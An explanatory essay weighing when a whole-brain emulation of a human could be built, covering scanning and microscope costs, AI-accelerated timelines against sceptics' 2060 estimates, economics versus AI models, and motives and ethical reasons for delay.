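| Finding the update rules | Choosing experiments and fitting models | One to three months to grow each batch of neurons |
| Inferring function from structure | Learning the pattern from data | Recording living animals, then mapping their brains |
| Testing the result | Designing tests and finding faults | Watching real animals learn |

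The largest saving would probably come from tracing. Paying people to check the tracing would cost around $180 billion even with PATHFINDER, so software that needed no checking would remove one of the biggest expenses in the project. The computing would cost far less. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an efficient program needs about 1,000 calculations per voxel, or 10^24 for the roughly 10^21 voxels in a human brain. That would take 33 years on a single H100 chip and cost about $600,000 at $2 an hour. An older method needs 100 times as many calculations, which would bring the cost to roughly $60 million.

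AI could also reduce the number of experiments by choosing the most informative ones, but it could not make a neuron mature faster. Molecular simulations avoid the wait for neurons to mature. Because each simulation follows a synapse continuously, researchers might need only a tenth or a hundredth as many simulations as experiments.

It is less clear that AI could find a way to scan a living brain in full detail. The main difficulty is getting a signal from each of some 170 trillion synapses without damaging the tissue, and nobody has a plausible method for that. The memo argues that the data rate would also have to be extraordinary, but it puts the information in a person's wiring at about 2 petabytes. Reading that over a year would take about 540 megabits a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

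### From human-level AI to a human replica

The memo appeared under the username djbinder. Its author is almost certainly Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, because the username's profile gives the same career as the biography in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, so the arithmetic needs checking.

Binder estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy today would need roughly 900,000 microscope-years, which Binder divides by 56 because a newer kind of microscope is 56 times faster. The newer microscope's images are not yet sharp enough to trace every neuron, and the estimate assumes that it would be just as fast on more finely prepared tissue. The estimate also assumes a single round of staining, which shows four to six kinds of protein.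 Four rounds would require four times as many microscopes.

Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. At 300 a year, 16,000 would take more than 50 years, so the project would need its own factory. Binder thinks 500 people could assemble them in a year from parts costing $0.8–1.6 billion, if suppliers could provide enough cameras and lasers. Another 1,000 to 2,000 people, or an equivalent number of robots, would process the tissue. AI might make the manufacturing easier too. In August 2026 Binder argued on AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If microscope production kept pace, starting from 300 a year, the total would reach 16,000 within six years even without a special factory.

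Two figures in the memo's appendix are wrong, though neither error changes the number of microscopes. The imaging time for each cubic millimetre of brain is given as 6.5 hours, but 16,000 microscopes working for a year would spend about 117 hours on each. A cubic millimetre of tissue enlarged 16 times in each direction would be 1.6 centimetres wide, not 16 as the appendix has it, so the gel in preparation at any one time would fill about 27 litres instead of 27 cubic metres.

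Binder then asks how long a human emulation would take if superintelligent AI removed every obstacle except the physical ones.

| Stage | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning a mouse, running the emulation and fixing faults |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemistry and the number of microscopes |
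| **Total** | **7–20 months** | |

The memo gives a best case of about 6 months, but the shortest times for each stage add up to 7. Finishing the human scan that quickly would also take far more than 16,000 microscopes, since three months of imaging would need about 64,000. With 16,000, the scan would take a year and the total would be 17 to 28 months. The estimate in the memo's summary, "several years", is more cautious than the one in its table of stages.

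If AI able to run such a project arrived in 2028 and the work took 28 months, the slower total, a human replica would be finished in 2030 or 2031. For the sceptics' date of 2060 to be right, the work would have to take 32 years, nearly 14 times as long.

Binder's estimates therefore support the claim that nobody will build a human replica before advanced AI, but they weaken the claim that one is decades away. Even a large donation now would make little difference to whether a replica comes before advanced AI. The field is too small to spend a billion dollars quickly, because new researchers need years of training. Binder calculates that $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would shorten the work afterwards by only about 0.3 months, since AI would redo most of the earlier work.

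However, the plan has a gap at what may be the hardest step. Binder regards the way neurons respond from moment to moment as well understood, so the plan has no separate stage for it. But the general equations don't supply the right values for each cell, and nobody can yet read those reliably from preserved tissue. In Binder's plan, AI would have to work out these values during two to four months of mouse tests. It might manage this, because AI is best at finding patterns in large sets of data, but nobody knows how many mice it would need.

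The plan also leaves out testing the human replica itself. Binder expects an emulation to run at up to five times natural speed, so checking that it stayed stable for a simulated year would take at least ten weeks.

These omissions could add years, but it is harder to see how they would add three decades. If each round of scanning, modelling and testing took two months, there would be time for 192 rounds between 2028 and 2060, and laboratories could try many approaches at once.

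### Whether the gains would multiply

Schons takes AI into account and still puts the first human emulation no earlier than the late 2040s. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps, each depending on the one before. Much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory practice. Researchers might also discover that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

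If a project has ten steps of equal length and AI makes seven of them instantaneous, the project finishes only about 3.3 times as fast, because the other three steps take as long as before.

But a speed-up of that size would change the date a great deal. If the work would take R years from 2028 without advanced AI, and AI removes a share r of that time, the replica arrives in the year 2028 + (1 − r) × R. The table applies this formula to the early and late ends of Schons's range, taken as 2048 and 2098.

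| Share of the remaining time that AI removes | If the date was 2048 | If the date was 2098 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2048 | 2098 |
| 50% | 2038 | 2063 |
| 80% | 2032 | 2042 |
| 90% | 2030 | 2035 |

Even if the date is 2098, AI would only have to cut the remaining time by about 54% to move it to 2060. Schons already allows for some help from AI, so the table may slightly overstate the effect.

Most of the physical waits that Schons describes last weeks or months. They are a good reason to expect that a replica would not appear within days of superintelligent AI, but they add up to decades only if researchers have to repeat them many times in sequence. The rest of the delay seems to come largely from shortages of money and trained people, which advanced AI could ease by doing researchers' work and directing robots.

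Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Binder's and Schons's. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data and the laws of physics. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Yet he thinks biologists could invent important new tools, such as better microscopes, at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for example by replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells.

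Amodei is more cautious about mind uploading. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks technical and social obstacles will probably keep it out of reach for the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. His caution is more notable because he runs a company that sells AI and has reason to emphasise what it can do. But it doesn't help the sceptics much, because if powerful AI arrived in 2028, the ten years would end in 2038, more than two decades before 2060.

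### Whether anyone would pay for it

A replica might not be built even if it became possible, because somebody has to want one enough to pay for it. One commercial reason to build one is labour, since a working copy of a skilled person could do that person's job. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, expect that developers could easily copy emulations and use them as cheap labour. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of this kind. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that ordinary AI already exists and would stay ahead of emulated brains.

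Binder estimates that one brain emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips, with an uncertainty range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at one to five times natural speed, each hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional, at about $200 an hour.

The emulation compares even less favorably with AI. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for between 3 and 9 cents. If an emulated person running at natural speed took three hours to write it, the cost would be $120,000, more than a million times as much. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too.

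Developers might compress an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. Binder cites an estimate that the brain's useful work takes about 10^15 operations a second. About 15 H100s could run at that rate for $30 an hour, well below a professional's wage. But a network trained only to match the emulation's behaviour would be a simulation rather than a replica, and it would still have to compete with AI designed for the job. So Binder seems right that nobody will build human replicas for their labour, provided that advanced AI comes first.

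Someone might still build a replica, because the same AI that made its labour worthless could also make the project much easier to afford. If the economy doubled every year for five years, $10 billion would be the same share of it as about $310 million is today. A single university or rich enthusiast might then be able to pay, so even a fairly weak motive could be enough.

### Medicine, survival and human values

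Medicine is the most respectable motive for replicating the brain. Rzeczpospolita's *Chcą stworzyć cyfrowego bliźniaka mózgu* reports that the Warwick researchers who proposed digital twins hope the twins will help doctors choose treatments and allow experiments that would be unethical on a living brain. Schons would like researchers to try some mental health experiments on a computer first.

These medical uses may not require a full replica, and the proposed digital twins would not be full replicas. A company that wants to know whether a drug will prevent a patient's seizures will use the cheapest model that can predict it. Companies are therefore likely to pay for better partial models, but they have less reason to pay for the last and hardest steps toward a full replica.

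The wish to survive death is different, because no AI system can take the place of a particular person. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes technologists who hope to keep minds going by freezing brains, augmenting them or uploading memories. In 2018 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid $10,000 to join a waiting list at Nectome, a start-up that wants to preserve brains so they can be copied later. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Nectome still does not offer the service.

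In a survey of more than 300 US physicians, the median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for future revival. But few doctors are experts on how brains store memories, so the survey is better evidence that some take the idea seriously than that it would work.

Cryonics customers have spent little so far. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan has more than 250 people in storage and charges $28,000 to $45,000 each. If all 250 had paid those prices, the total would be $7–11 million, about a thousandth of the $10 billion that Binder thinks a fast project would spend on equipment. A few billionaires could change that. But survival requires an individual replica, which is harder to make than a generic one, and someone whose brain is already preserved can wait. Scanning destroys the brain, so whoever looked after it would have good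 reason to let others go first. The wish to survive makes it likely that somebody will eventually try to build a replica, but it creates less pressure to do so by any particular date.

Some people also hope that replicas could help make AI safe. An emulated person would have human values from the start, so researchers could study those values directly or trust the emulation with important decisions. Schons became interested in the field for a similar reason but is now less sure of it because AI is developing so quickly.

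Binder thinks this motive is weak. AI models already learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. One emulated person would not represent everyone, and small errors in the update rules might produce someone who was, in effect, drunk or insane. Binder puts the chance that emulations would be useful for safety at 10%, and the chance that countries could then agree to halt AI development for long enough also at 10%, which gives a 1% chance of both. Both estimates are guesses, but the halt matters because without one, AI would probably be far ahead before the first emulation was ready.

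### Reasons to hold back

A halt would also slow the work on replicas if it prevented AI from becoming good enough to do the research. In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, governments respond to a series of disasters in the 2030s by banning AI more capable than the leading model of 2030. People continue to do the most important science, and by 2080 a company is only just attempting its first human emulation. The scenario is not a forecast, but it describes one way the sceptics could be right about 2060. Such a ban is not far-fetched, since Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

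Emma, the emulation in the story, also illustrates an ethical reason for delay. Her developers start with averages from the scans of thousands of volunteers, which produce little coherent thought. They then adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, during much of which she may be conscious and confused. At Binder's estimate of the running cost, one million years at natural speed would cost about $350 trillion, so real developers would need a much better starting point. But they would probably still have to run faulty versions to find the faults, and some of those versions might suffer. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. If governments agreed, legal restrictions could delay a human replica for longer than the biological obstacles would.

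Research on replicas could also be dangerous long before it succeeded. A partial copy of the brain might reveal learning methods that companies could use to build more powerful AI, without bringing a whole replica much closer. A commenter on the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees with its conclusion but makes an exception for wiring maps and is enthusiastic about some mapping projects. People who worry about AI could therefore support mapping, the most expensive part of the work, while opposing the rest.
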